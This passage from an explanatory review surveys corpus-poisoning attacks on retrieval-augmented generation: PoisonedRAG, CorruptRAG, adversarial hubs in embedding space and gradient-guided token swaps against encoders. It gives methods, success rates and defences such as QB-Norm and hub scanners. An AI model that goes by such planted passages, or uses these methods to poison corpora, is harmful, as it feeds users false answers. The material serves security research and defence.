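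A relevant passage with one extra sentence still answers the question, so it is defensible for a retriever to rank it in the top five. The harm comes from the content of the added sentence, which the retrievers didn't penalise. All five retrievers ranked passages with hateful sentences in the top five slightly more often than passages with random sentences of similar length.

An attacker can generate a relevant passage instead of finding one to edit. Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write relevant passages of about 100 words and inserted the unrelated sentence into them. With the retrievers, these passages ranked first in 15% to 39% of trials, compared with 2.5% to 10% for edited passages from the corpus. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because generated text is more coherent and complete. Another likely reason is that an edited passage has to outrank its own clean original, which is still in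 the corpus, while a generated passage has no original to compete with.

They then trained classifiers to spot the manipulated passages. The better one missed at most 2.2% of passages with copied questions but wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary MS MARCO passages. Filtering with it would remove about 106,000 sound passages from a corpus of 8.8 million. A second classifier, trained to recognise inserted hateful sentences, missed about a quarter of the MS MARCO passages in which other unrelated sentences had been inserted. All the retrievers, rerankers and judges in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, as BGE-large was easier to fool with inserted sentences than BGE-base.

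### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Tamber and Lin measured only ranking and relevance. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, also set out to change the answer, and they gave each step its own condition. The retrieval condition is that the adversarial passage *p* reaches the top *k* for the target question *q*. The generation condition is that the language model *F* gives the attacker's answer *a* when *p* is the only passage it receives:

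$$p \in \text{top-}k(q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(q, \{p\}) = a$$

The second condition is an approximation because it tests *p* alone. In a real system, the model usually receives *p* alongside other passages, which may contradict it. The attacker can't read the corpus, so they can't test *p* with those passages. But a passage that leads the model to the intended answer on its own is at least a reasonable candidate to do so alongside others.

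Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet. A passage that only repeats the question satisfies the retrieval condition very well but contains no claim for the model to repeat. A detailed false story may lead the model to repeat a false claim, but each sentence about names, dates and circumstances can move the passage's embedding further from the question.

Zou and colleagues solved this by writing the passage in two parts, one for each condition. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer "Tim Cook", they had GPT-4 write a short account in which Cook leaves Apple for OpenAI. They then gave a language model the question with only that account as context. If it didn't answer "Tim Cook", they asked for a new account, up to 50 times, though on average it took between one and three attempts. Finally, they put the question in front of the account,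 which makes the passage rank highly without weakening the account's effect.

The main experiments used 100 questions for each of three corpora: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million Wikipedia passages) and MS MARCO. Zou and colleagues added five adversarial passages per question, and the retriever, Contriever, returned five passages to the language model, PaLM 2. The first figure in each cell is the answer success rate, and the second is the share of the top five passages that were adversarial.

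| Text in each of the five added passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3%, 100% | 6%, 100% | 2%, 100% |
| False account only | 69%, 48% | 100%, 99% | 57%, 36% |
| Question and false account | 97%, 96% | 99%, 100% | 91%, 89% |

In the first row, copies of the question are retrieved every time but almost never produce the false answer. This gives a rough baseline for how often the model gives that answer when no passage suggests it. The copied question was unnecessary on HotpotQA, where questions tend to be long and full of specific names, so a false account probably repeats much of their wording anyway.

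The attack worked about as well on seven other language models, including GPT-4, with answer success between 88% and 98%. It also remained effective on the 21 million Wikipedia passages used in the Dense Passage Retrieval experiments. A program measured answer success by looking for the false answer anywhere in the response, which can overcount. When the researchers checked GPT-4's responses to the Natural Questions set by hand, its answer success fell from 97% to 92%.

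The attacker added five passages, and the system retrieved five. The attacker's text filled 96% of the retrieved places, so the language model saw almost nothing else. It answered from the passages it received, as it was meant to. The headline result is therefore better evidence of how easily a copied question gets a passage retrieved than of how a model handles a real disagreement between sources.

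### What changed the result and what did not

Most design choices made little difference to PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, answer success stayed between 95% and 97% with three different encoders, and scoring by cosine instead of dot product gave 99%. Putting the question after the false account lowered answer success by one point. Weaker language models could write the accounts nearly as well as GPT-4. A version that uses the encoder's parameters to optimise the opening words took slightly more of the top places on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but it didn't consistently improve answer success, which fell from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues suspect that swapping words to raise similarity sometimes damaged the meaning, another case of the two conditions conflicting.

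The balance between false and genuine passages mattered much more. When the researchers varied how many of the five passages in the model's input were false, the attack's success rate rose with the number of false passages and became very high once that number passed three. Retrieving more passages than the attacker had added lowered the success rate, because the extra passages were genuine. Even with 50 passages, at most five of them false, the attack succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions.

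Two more elaborate systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, check whether retrieved passages are relevant before relying on them. Answer success against them was 73% to 87%. The false passages are relevant, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject them.

Zou and colleagues tried three simple defences besides retrieving more passages. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered answer success to 87% on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS MARCO. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, didn't separate false passages from genuine ones, because the GPT-4 text and the copied question are both normal prose. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect, because each false passage was worded differently. The five passages for a question do share their opening sentence, which a filter for partial matches could detect, but an attacker who knew of the filter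 could reword that sentence in each passage.

Ordinary quality checks would be unlikely to reveal the attack. When the researchers asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions, 0.3% retrieved an adversarial passage and no answers changed as a result.

### Why thinly covered questions are easier to capture

Suppose a system returns five passages. The table shows invented scores for two questions, one that many sources answer and one about the imaginary town of Norvale that almost no sources answer.

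| | "Does vitamin C prevent colds?" | "Does the Norvale ferry carry bicycles?" |
|---|---|---|
| Five best genuine passages | 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.61, 0.52, 0.50, 0.47 |
| One false passage scoring 0.80 | Sixth, so not returned | First |
| One false passage scoring 0.84 | Fourth | First |
| Five false passages scoring 0.84 | Take two of the five places | Take all five places |

If *m* false passages share a score and *g* genuine passages score higher, the number of false passages in the top *k* is

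$$\min\bigl(m,\ \max(0,\ k-g)\bigr)$$

For the vitamin question, a false passage needs a similarity score above 0.81 to be retrieved. If it scores 0.84, it is retrieved along with four genuine passages, which the language model can use to detect the error. Adding four more copies with the same score gains the attacker only one more place.

For the ferry question, a mediocre false passage ranks first. Of the four genuine passages below it, only the one scoring 0.78 mentions bicycles and so contradicts the false claim. The others cover the ferry's timetable and history. Five false passages displace the 0.78 passage from the results.

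This distinction between retrieved passages and passages that answer the question helps explain why PoisonedRAG kept a 41% success rate with 50 passages. Most of the 45 or more genuine passages probably didn't contain the correct answer, so they didn't contradict the malicious ones.

The standard test questions look more like the ferry question than the vitamin one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to count how many of the top five passages were relevant for 50 questions from Natural Questions, without any attack. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. An encyclopedia tends to state a fact once or twice, while the web may repeat a popular fact thousands of times. Attack success rates measured on these corpora may therefore overstate the danger for well-covered questions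 on the open web, but they are a fair guide for obscure questions and for company documents that state each rule once.

Corpus size matters mainly because a larger corpus may contain more passages that compete with the attacker's for retrieval. When Zou and colleagues moved from 2.7 million passages to 21 million, attack success on the Natural Questions set fell only from 97% to 95%. A thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), cites a reproduction by J. Lin in which success declined as the corpus grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. The two findings are compatible because growing a collection from 30 documents to 1,000 may add several that answer the question, while another 18 million passages about other subjects add no competition.

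### One false passage against several true ones

Adding five passages for every question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice, so Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker only one. Their attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the copied question but changes the claim that follows it. The passage includes the correct answer but describes it as something outdated sources still repeat, and it presents the false answer as the latest finding. One version uses a fixed template for these statements, and the other uses a language model to turn them into smoother prose.

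The table gives the range of answer success rates across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, with one adversarial passage per question and five passages retrieved.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one passage | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed pattern | 89–97% | 84–98% | 85–94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–95% | 89–97% | 86–96% |

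The improvement comes from how the language model responds to the retrieved passage. Both attacks begin with the same copied question, and the retriever returned their passages for at least 95% of questions.

Zhang and colleagues report that a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded more than half the time. Their claim that the attack works only when false passages outnumber those with the correct answer is therefore too strong. Their count of relevant passages makes the result less surprising, since many questions have only one or two passages that contradict the false one, and some may have none.

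Zhang and colleagues' test with extra true passages shows more clearly what CorruptRAG changes. They added five passages with the correct answer for every target question and doubled the number of passages retrieved to ten. With GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, PoisonedRAG's answer success fell to 14% on Natural Questions, 1% on HotpotQA and 17% on MS MARCO, while CorruptRAG's stayed between 72% and 81%. They present adding true passages as a defence, but an operator could hardly use it, because it requires knowing which questions are under attack and what the right answers are. It is more useful as an experiment on how poisoned passages compete with true ones.

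PoisonedRAG's claim competes with the other retrieved passages, so adding true passages can outweigh it. CorruptRAG's passage gives the model a reason to discount the others. If it says that many older sources are mistaken, five passages with the older answer are consistent with that claim. Outnumbering the false passage is therefore a much weaker protection against CorruptRAG, though it still reduced the attack's success by 14 to 24 percentage points.

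The story doesn't have to make sense. In one example, the question is who hosted and won the first football World Cup. The answer is Uruguay, and no new data could change the result of a tournament played in 1930, but GPT-4o-mini accepted a passage in which the latest data confirmed Brazil.

Unlike PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG requires the attacker to know the correct answer. This is trivial for a public fact but harder for a company's unpublished policy, unless the attacker can query the system first. The method also suits questions with one short answer better than requests for advice or a summary, which may have no single answer to dismiss.

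Later work supports the basic mechanism but suggests that the success rates are less general. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five attacks, each adding one passage, on eight language models from four companies. The paper's own attack names the correct answer, denies it and explains why the false one is better. The denial contributed more than any other component tested. But which attack worked best, and how well, depended strongly on the model, so a result on GPT-4o-mini can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

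### How realistic the assumptions are

An attacker must know a question at least approximately to copy it, but can get the wording wrong and usually still succeed. The best evidence is a test in which Zou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write five paraphrases of each question. The adversarial passages, written for the original wording, still took 83% of the top five places on Natural Questions, 70% on MS MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA.

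The attack can be less effective when the attacker guesses the wrong subject or the system writes its own searches. In one experiment, a language-model agent read the question and chose what to look up, often using a short search phrase instead of the full question. PoisonedRAG's answer success fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. These figures don't separate cases where the passages failed to appear from cases where the agent saw them and still answered correctly.

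The attacker chooses the target, which makes the query easier to guess. Someone promoting a product can predict that people will ask whether it is safe, how much it costs and how it compares with its main rival. Predicting what a doctor will ask about one patient's notes is much harder. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack designed for cases where the attacker doesn't know the query in advance, so guessing it isn't always necessary.

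Getting the text into the corpus is the least tested step. In these experiments, the researchers placed adversarial passages directly into their own copy of the corpus, so every success rate assumes that the text is already there. If only one attempt in ten got that far, a 97% answer success rate would mean that fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded overall. To argue that this step is feasible, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But an edit must also survive until someone copies the page into a corpus, and editors might quickly remove a paragraph that opens with a question and then claims that Tim Cook has moved to OpenAI.

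The difficulty of inserting text varies greatly with the source. A search service may never index a new web page, whereas a review or an email usually gets in. An internal wiki is closed to outsiders but often open to every employee. Zhurekbay and colleagues defend the limit of one short passage on the grounds that a person may be able to change one paragraph or entry but not coordinate many.

The experiments also treat each adversarial text as a complete passage. Real systems split documents by their own rules, some into passages of 1,000 tokens or more. If the attacker adds 40 words to someone else's page, the system may embed them together with several hundred words of unrelated text, which would weaken the resemblance to the question. It may also separate the copied question from the false claim. An attacker who controls the whole page can reduce both risks by keeping it short.

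## Why one passage can rank highly for many queries

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG aim each passage at one question, so an attacker who wants to influence the answers to a thousand questions has to write at least a thousand passages. A single passage that ranked highly for all of them would take far less work. Some texts and images rank highly for many unrelated queries by accident, and an attacker can produce the same effect deliberately.

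A hub is a point in embedding space that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. In a search system, it is an item that reaches the top *k* for far more queries than its content would explain. The standard test collection MS COCO has 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, five per image, so a perfect caption search would rank each image first five times. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched this collection with ImageBind, an encoder that places text, images and sound in one embedding space. The most common natural hub ranked first for 102 captions.

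### Where natural hubs come from

On a flat surface, one point can be the nearest neighbour of at most six others. If there were seven, at least one would be closer to another of them than to the shared point. The limit rises to 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24 dimensions. Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so geometry puts almost no limit on how many points can have the same hub as their nearest neighbour.

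That makes hubs possible, and a second property makes them likely. Let **m** be the average of all the query embeddings, and write each query as **q** = **m** + **r**, where **r** is whatever distinguishes it from the average. A passage's dot product with the query then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

The first part is the same for every query, so a passage that points slightly towards **m** has an advantage in every search. The second part depends on the query but is usually tiny for unrelated texts, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An advantage of 0.1 is therefore enough to outrank most unrelated passages for many queries, but not a passage that matches the query.

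*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) found that glossaries and overviews were no more hub-like than random passages, even though they touch on many subjects. The study checked 1,500 of them in a corpus of 100,000 finance and biomedical documents. The natural hubs in that corpus were also mild. Among the most frequently retrieved 1% of documents, the median one reached the top ten for about six of 5,571 test queries, compared with an average of about half a query per document.

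### The best point to aim at

An attacker can do much better than these accidents by choosing the embedding first and then looking for content that produces it. Suppose the attacker has a sample of *n* queries whose embeddings **q**₁ to **q**ₙ all have length 1. The passage's embedding **v** also has length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The average cosine with the queries is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{q}_i = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m} = \|\mathbf{m}\|\cos\theta$$

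where **m** is now the mean of the sample and θ is the angle between **v** and **m**. The average is highest when θ is zero, so the best **v** points along the mean, and its average cosine equals the mean's length. That length depends on how similar the queries are to one another:

$$\|\mathbf{m}\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{q}_j$$

The right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs of queries, including each query paired with itself. If 100 queries have an average cosine of 0.2 with one another, their mean has a length of 0.46, and if the average cosine is 0.8, the length is 0.90. Tightly bunched queries are therefore easier to cover with one passage.

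Three queries with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are mutually perpendicular, so each pair has a cosine similarity of 0. An attacker's passage whose embedding points in the direction of their mean, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), has a cosine of 0.577 with each query. If the best genuine passages for the three queries score 0.70, 0.55 and 0.50, the attacker's passage ranks first for the second and third. A copy of the first query would score 1 on that query and 0 on the others. The attacker's advantage shrinks as unrelated queries are added, because the mean of *n* perpendicular queries has a cosine of 1/√*n* with each, or 0.1 for a hundred.

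Copying a typical query is a poor substitute for aiming at the mean. On average, a query's mean cosine with the sample is ‖**m**‖², which is smaller than the mean's ‖**m**‖ unless all the queries are identical. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, hubs aimed at the mean ranked first for about 85% of captions, compared with 11.8% for hubs aimed at the most central real caption.

However, the passage with the highest average similarity doesn't always capture the most queries. Suppose there are four perpendicular queries and a passage needs a similarity score of 0.55 to be retrieved. The mean of all four scores 0.5 on each and captures none, while the mean of any three scores 0.577 on those three and captures all three. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, start with the goal of maximizing the number of queries captured, but switch to maximizing the average because the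 attacker can't read the corpus and so doesn't know the score needed for each query. In their tests, passages closer to the mean reached the top ten more often.

An attacker who can add several passages can split the queries into groups and aim one passage at each group's mean. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. They group similar queries with *k*-means, a standard clustering method that beat most of the alternatives they tried.

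### One image for 21,000 captions

To make a hub, Zhang and colleagues took a random image from MS COCO and 100 random captions. They adjusted the image in 1,000 small steps to bring its embedding closer to the captions' mean. They limited each colour value's change to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the image still showed its original subject. The altered image ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, about 200 times as many as the most common natural hub.

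The derivation explains how one image can match so many captions. The average cosine between unrelated captions in ImageBind was 0.219, which predicts an average cosine of about 0.47 between the captions and their centre. The measured value was 0.454. The altered image averaged 0.392 with the captions, while genuine images averaged 0.311 with their own captions, so the altered image typically matched a caption better than the caption's own image did.

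The harm depends on how many results the searcher sees. With the hub in the collection, a correct image ranked first for 10.9% of captions instead of 48.4%. But the hub takes up only one place, so a correct image still appeared in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% without the hub.

Caption-to-image search is unusually easy to attack. ImageBind places text and images in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a correct image scores low against its caption and a hub can easily outrank it. When Zhang and colleagues searched for bird photographs using other photographs, the hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder. The hubs reached the top ten far more often, but the collection had only 200 images.

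Text search can be even harder to attack with a single passage. When Ben-Tov and Sharif optimised one passage for a broad mix of MS MARCO queries, it almost never reached the top ten for most of the encoders they tested. That corpus is so large that most queries probably have at least ten good matches. The result for the 21,000 captions shows how many queries a hub can rank highly for when genuine matches score low, but it is a poor estimate of how many a single passage could affect in a large text search engine.

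### Hubs for a single subject

An attacker can average the embeddings of only the queries on one subject, which are closer together and therefore easier for one passage to match. A scammer selling a fake cancer cure, for example, gains little from appearing in searches for car parts.

Zhang and colleagues built such hubs in two ways. The first was to average all the captions containing a chosen word. These hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with that word and in the top ten for 61.7%, but in the top ten for under 1% of captions overall. The second was to divide the captions into 1,000 clusters using *k*-means and target one cluster. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of captions overall.

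The perfect score for clusters came under favorable conditions. The researchers chose clusters that were tightly bunched in the encoder's own space, and they tested the hubs on the same captions they had built them from. In a harder test, they built hubs from other datasets' text and tried them on MS COCO captions in the same cluster. These hubs still ranked first for 72% to 97% of the captions, so an attacker doesn't need the users' exact queries if similar ones are available.

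Hubs meant to match queries on any subject depended more on the sample of text used to build them. Hubs built from descriptions of video clips ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions, while hubs built from text about birds ranked first for 4.8%.

### Attacking an unknown encoder

These attacks assume white-box access. To test black-box access, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three encoders and tried them on a fourth. The results were either very good or almost worthless:

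| Encoder under attack | Captions for which the hub ranked first |
|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 0.1% |

The two successes aren't independent, because ImageBind reuses the core image encoder of OpenCLIP-ViT. When either was the target, the other was among the three encoders the attacker had. The attack therefore transferred to a closely related encoder and hardly at all to others. This limits attackers less than it seems to, since many services use one of a few popular encoders. An attacker can also send test images to the target encoder and keep the changes that raise the score. With 100,000 tries, this got a hub ranked first for between 0.7% and 5% of captions.

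The researchers also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database. The application used a private variant of CLIP, the model family that OpenCLIP reproduces, and the researchers built their hubs using OpenCLIP-ViT. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. An attacker therefore doesn't need the exact model, but the result is weak evidence about large commercial services because the target was a tutorial application loaded with the same 200 bird photographs.

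### Why images are easier to steer than text

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. An attacker can use the encoder's parameters to calculate whether raising or lowering each value brings the embedding closer to the target. Thousands of changes too small to notice can together move the embedding a long way. Even when Zhang and colleagues halved the permitted change to 8 out of 255, the hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions.

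Text can't be changed in tiny steps the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can replace "cat" with "car", but there is nothing halfway between them, and each replacement shifts the embedding abruptly, with an effect that is hard to predict. Readers can also see every change. The attacker can still use the calculation that works for pixels to find promising words, but has to test them one by one, and the best choices often make no sense together.

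Finding text whose embedding is close to the ideal one is difficult but possible. Pathak and Sharma searched for 32-token texts that would act as hubs, and the texts they found had an average cosine similarity of 0.864 with the ideal embedding. These texts were gibberish, which a reader or a filter might notice.

### Why some encoders are more susceptible

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked nine text encoders and found that they differed widely in how easily one passage could cover many queries. Encoders that score by dot product were generally more susceptible than those that score by cosine. The derivation above fixes the length of **v** at 1, but a dot product also increases with vector length, and the passages that succeeded against these encoders had unusually long vectors.

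Among the encoders that use cosine similarity, those with more anisotropic embeddings, which crowd into one part of the space, tended to be more susceptible to attack. The average cosine similarity between a toxic statement and unrelated search queries was 0.685 for E5 and 0.016 for MiniLM, and E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM.

When all texts score highly against each other, a hub passage benefits more than genuine passages do. A simple model shows why. Suppose every embedding contains the same common component, which gives unrelated texts a cosine of *a*. A hub made up only of that component has a cosine of √*a* with every query, which is higher than *a*. With E5's figure, unrelated passages score 0.69 and the hub scores 0.83, so a genuine passage must get 45% of the way from an unrelated text's score to a perfect match to beat the hub. With MiniLM's figure, the hub scores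 only 0.13, and a genuine passage needs to get 11% of the way.

Real embeddings are messier than this, and Ben-Tov and Sharif present the link as a correlation. E5 and MiniLM also differ in size, training and number of dimensions. The researchers didn't run the direct test, which would be to change an encoder's anisotropy while keeping everything else the same. They suggest training encoders to spread their embeddings out, and they cite earlier work in which anisotropy seemed unrelated to ordinary performance. If so, the change might do little harm to ordinary performance, but they didn't try it.

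The third factor was how varied the targeted queries were. Broad mixtures were harder to cover than queries about one person or product, as expected, because the mean of the query embeddings is shorter when the queries are more varied.

### Lowering the scores of hubs

Researchers worked on natural hubs long before anyone treated them as a security problem, and their usual remedy is to penalise items that score highly for everything. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, Querybank Normalisation (QB-Norm), which keeps a bank of typical queries. When the top result for a new query *q* is an item *p* that also ranks highly for queries in the bank, the system replaces its score with

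$$\frac{e^{\,\beta s(q,p)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\,\beta s(b,p)}}$$

Here *b* runs over the bank queries most similar to *p*, and the constant β sets the strength of the correction. An item that resembles many typical queries has a large denominator, so its score falls.

| Type of hub | Ranked first for its target queries, without QB-Norm | With QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
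| One cluster of captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

QB-Norm worked very well against hubs that match queries on all subjects, and it slightly improved ordinary search. It did little against hubs that match queries on only one subject, because a bank of typical queries contains few about any one subject, so these hubs look normal. The attackers hadn't designed their hubs to evade the method.

An operator could add queries on every subject to the bank, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that a representative bank might need millions or billions of them. The system also has to redo the calculation when someone adds an item, or the new item goes unpenalised until the next update. With a faster version of the method, the hubs for all subjects returned to the top ten for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% with the full version.

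### Searching the corpus for hubs

An operator can look for hubs, the items that rank highly for many queries, and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner, developed largely at Cisco, that runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results. It flags items whose counts are far above the median. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item cover many different subjects, as they would for a hub designed to rank highly on any subject.

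On each of two image collections with about 5,000 items and ten planted hubs, nine of the scanner's ten highest-scoring items were hubs. The top 20 included all ten hubs, so half of those alerts were false. On a collection of financial texts with five planted hubs, the top five items were exactly those hubs. These are good results, but the researchers optimised the hubs directly as embeddings, without finding an image or text that produces them. A real attacker's hub may be weaker and so less conspicuous.

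The false-alarm rate on a large corpus is less certain. Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Reviewing the top 0.1% would mean reading 1,000 passages, all presumably harmless. They propose investigating only scores above 10, because no passage in this scan scored above 10 and planted hubs scored 13 to 17 in other tests. But those tests used much smaller collections, and the researchers did not check whether hubs planted among the million passages would score as high.

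Hostile hubs that targeted one subject were again harder to find. One test included ten of them and 15 harmless hubs that ranked for all subjects. The operator reviewed only the scanner's top ten items, which were all harmless hubs. When the scanner used only queries on the targeted subject, it found all ten hostile hubs. An operator who doesn't know which subject is under attack would have to repeat the scan for each one and review the extra false alarms.

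Pathak and Sharma reached a different conclusion with a similar count. Their system tests each document against 5,571 queries before adding it to the index and holds back any that would reach the top ten for too many of them. In the main test, it caught every hub optimised as an embedding, including those aimed at a single subject, and an average of 91% of the gibberish texts over five runs. Counting by subject did not improve detection. They argue that embeddings are so close together that a passage can't rank for a whole subject without also ranking for queries outside it.

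Much of the disagreement may come from how the two systems raise alerts. The Cisco scanner flags a fixed number of items, so stronger hubs can push weaker ones off the list. Pathak and Sharma hold back everything above a fixed threshold, so one hub can't hide another. Their threshold is also very low, at about four of the 5,571 queries.

A low threshold catches more harmless documents. It held back about 1% of ordinary documents, or roughly 10,000 in a corpus of a million, and 86% of the natural hubs. Some natural hubs may be retrieved often because many people need them, and the count doesn't distinguish these from hostile ones. Pathak and Sharma would make that distinction by checking where the document came from.

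Neither study tested attackers who adapt their hubs to the detector. An attacker who targets a single query doesn't need a hub. In a second paper, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), Pathak and Sharma aimed ten documents at one query. The documents filled all of its top ten places, and individually they nearly always passed the hub test.

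## Attacks that optimise text against the encoder

An attacker who has worked out the best embedding for a passage still needs a text that produces it. Nobody can write such a text by intuition, so attackers use a program that swaps words and keeps the swaps that raise the similarity score. The results are mostly gibberish, but they can outrank good passages, even for queries the attacker has never seen.

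### Estimating the effect of a swap

The program can't try every text. A passage of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about 10¹³⁵ forms, as Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate. It therefore starts from some existing text and improves it step by step. If the attacker has *n* sample queries with embeddings **q**₁ to **q**ₙ, the goal is the token sequence *a* whose embedding **p**(*a*) has the highest average score:

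$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}(a)$$

An encoder begins by looking up a vector for each token in a fixed table. Tokens can't change by small amounts, but the numbers in these vectors can, at least on paper. The gradient **g** at one position lists how fast the score rises or falls as each number in that token's vector changes. Extending those rates in a straight line gives an estimate for any swap:

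$$\text{score after swap} \approx \text{score now} + (\mathbf{e}_{\text{new}}-\mathbf{e}_{\text{old}})\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

Here **e** is a token's vector. The old token is the same for every candidate, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary by **e**_new · **g** in a single multiplication. This technique, called HotFlip, dates from a 2018 attack on text classifiers.

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built this loop around it:

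1. Start from a random passage in the corpus.
2. Pick one token position at random and a batch of 64 sample queries.
3. Calculate the gradient and list the 100 tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Put each of the 100 into the passage, run the encoder and compute the real score.
5. Keep the best one if it beats the current token, and return to step 2.

Suppose the passage scores 0.40 and the program has picked the position that holds "lamp", with the vector (1, 0). The gradient there is (0.1, 0.3). With invented numbers, three candidates compare as follows:

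| Candidate | Token vector | Estimated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cycle" | (1, 1) | 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.49 |
| "boat" | (0, 1) | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.58 |
| "tax" | (2, −1) | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 | Not tested |

The program tests the two promising candidates and keeps "boat", although "cycle" had the higher estimate. Swapping a token is a large change, and the straight-line estimate is accurate only for small ones. When Su and colleagues checked the estimates, the top-ranked token was the best swap 9% of the time, and the best swap was among the top ten 58% of the time. The loop therefore tests many candidates instead of taking the top-ranked one.

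Even so, the estimate greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Zhong and colleagues ran 5,000 steps per passage, which means at most 500,000 tests. Many encoders have a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so testing every possible swap in a 50-token passage just once would take about 1.5 million tests.

### The 2023 baseline

Zhong and colleagues optimised 50-token passages on one set of queries and tested them on another. To make several passages, they grouped the sample queries with *k*-means and optimised one passage for each group. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). The table gives the retrieval success rate in the top 20 on Natural Questions, with the published figure first and the rerun second.

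| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2%, 80.1% | 98.1%, 97.2% | 99.4%, 99.2% |
| Contriever (MS MARCO) | 0.5%, 48.4% | 52.5%, 84.0% | 80.9%, 96.0% |
| DPR (Natural Questions) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 3.8%, 1.3% | 18.8%, 7.0% |
| DPR (several datasets) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 10.6%, 7.0% | 28.3%, 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0%, 1.0% | 14.7%, 14.3% | 34.3%, 34.5% |

One adversarial passage among 2.7 million reached most queries on Contriever, which was trained without human labels. The other four retrievers were trained on labelled questions and passages, and in the original paper a single passage reached at most 1.0% of queries on any of them. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for each of the five retrievers.

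The rerun by Li and colleagues casts doubt on one of those low figures, the 0.5% for Contriever after training on MS MARCO. They suspect a typo, but a typo in one cell wouldn't explain why the rerun also produced much higher figures for 10 and 50 passages, and they hadn't received an explanation from the original team. The finding that one passage barely affects a supervised retriever is secure for DPR and ANCE, but doubtful for this version of Contriever.

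The optimised passages make no sense to a reader, but some of their words are related to the questions they target. A passage aimed at basketball questions contained "bulls" and "russell", the names of a team and a player.

Passages optimised on Natural Questions also worked in very different collections, so relevant words can't fully explain their success. On Contriever, a set of fifty reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of finance questions and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers.

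Vector length is a better explanation, because Contriever scores passages by dot product, and longer vectors raise that score. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the vectors of ordinary passages had an average length of 1.69, and those of optimised passages 8.51. When Zhong and colleagues scored by cosine instead, the attack's success fell from 99.4% to zero. They had optimised those passages for the dot product, though, so the test doesn't show that cosine would stop an attacker who optimised for it.

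None of the passages built for Contriever reached BM25's top 20. Zhong and colleagues also tried to optimise passages for groups of queries directly against BM25, but the program produced a single common word, such as "what", repeated 50 times. Those passages also failed, since BM25 gives common words little weight. This result concerns broad groups of queries, and an attacker who knows the query can still do well under BM25 by copying its words.

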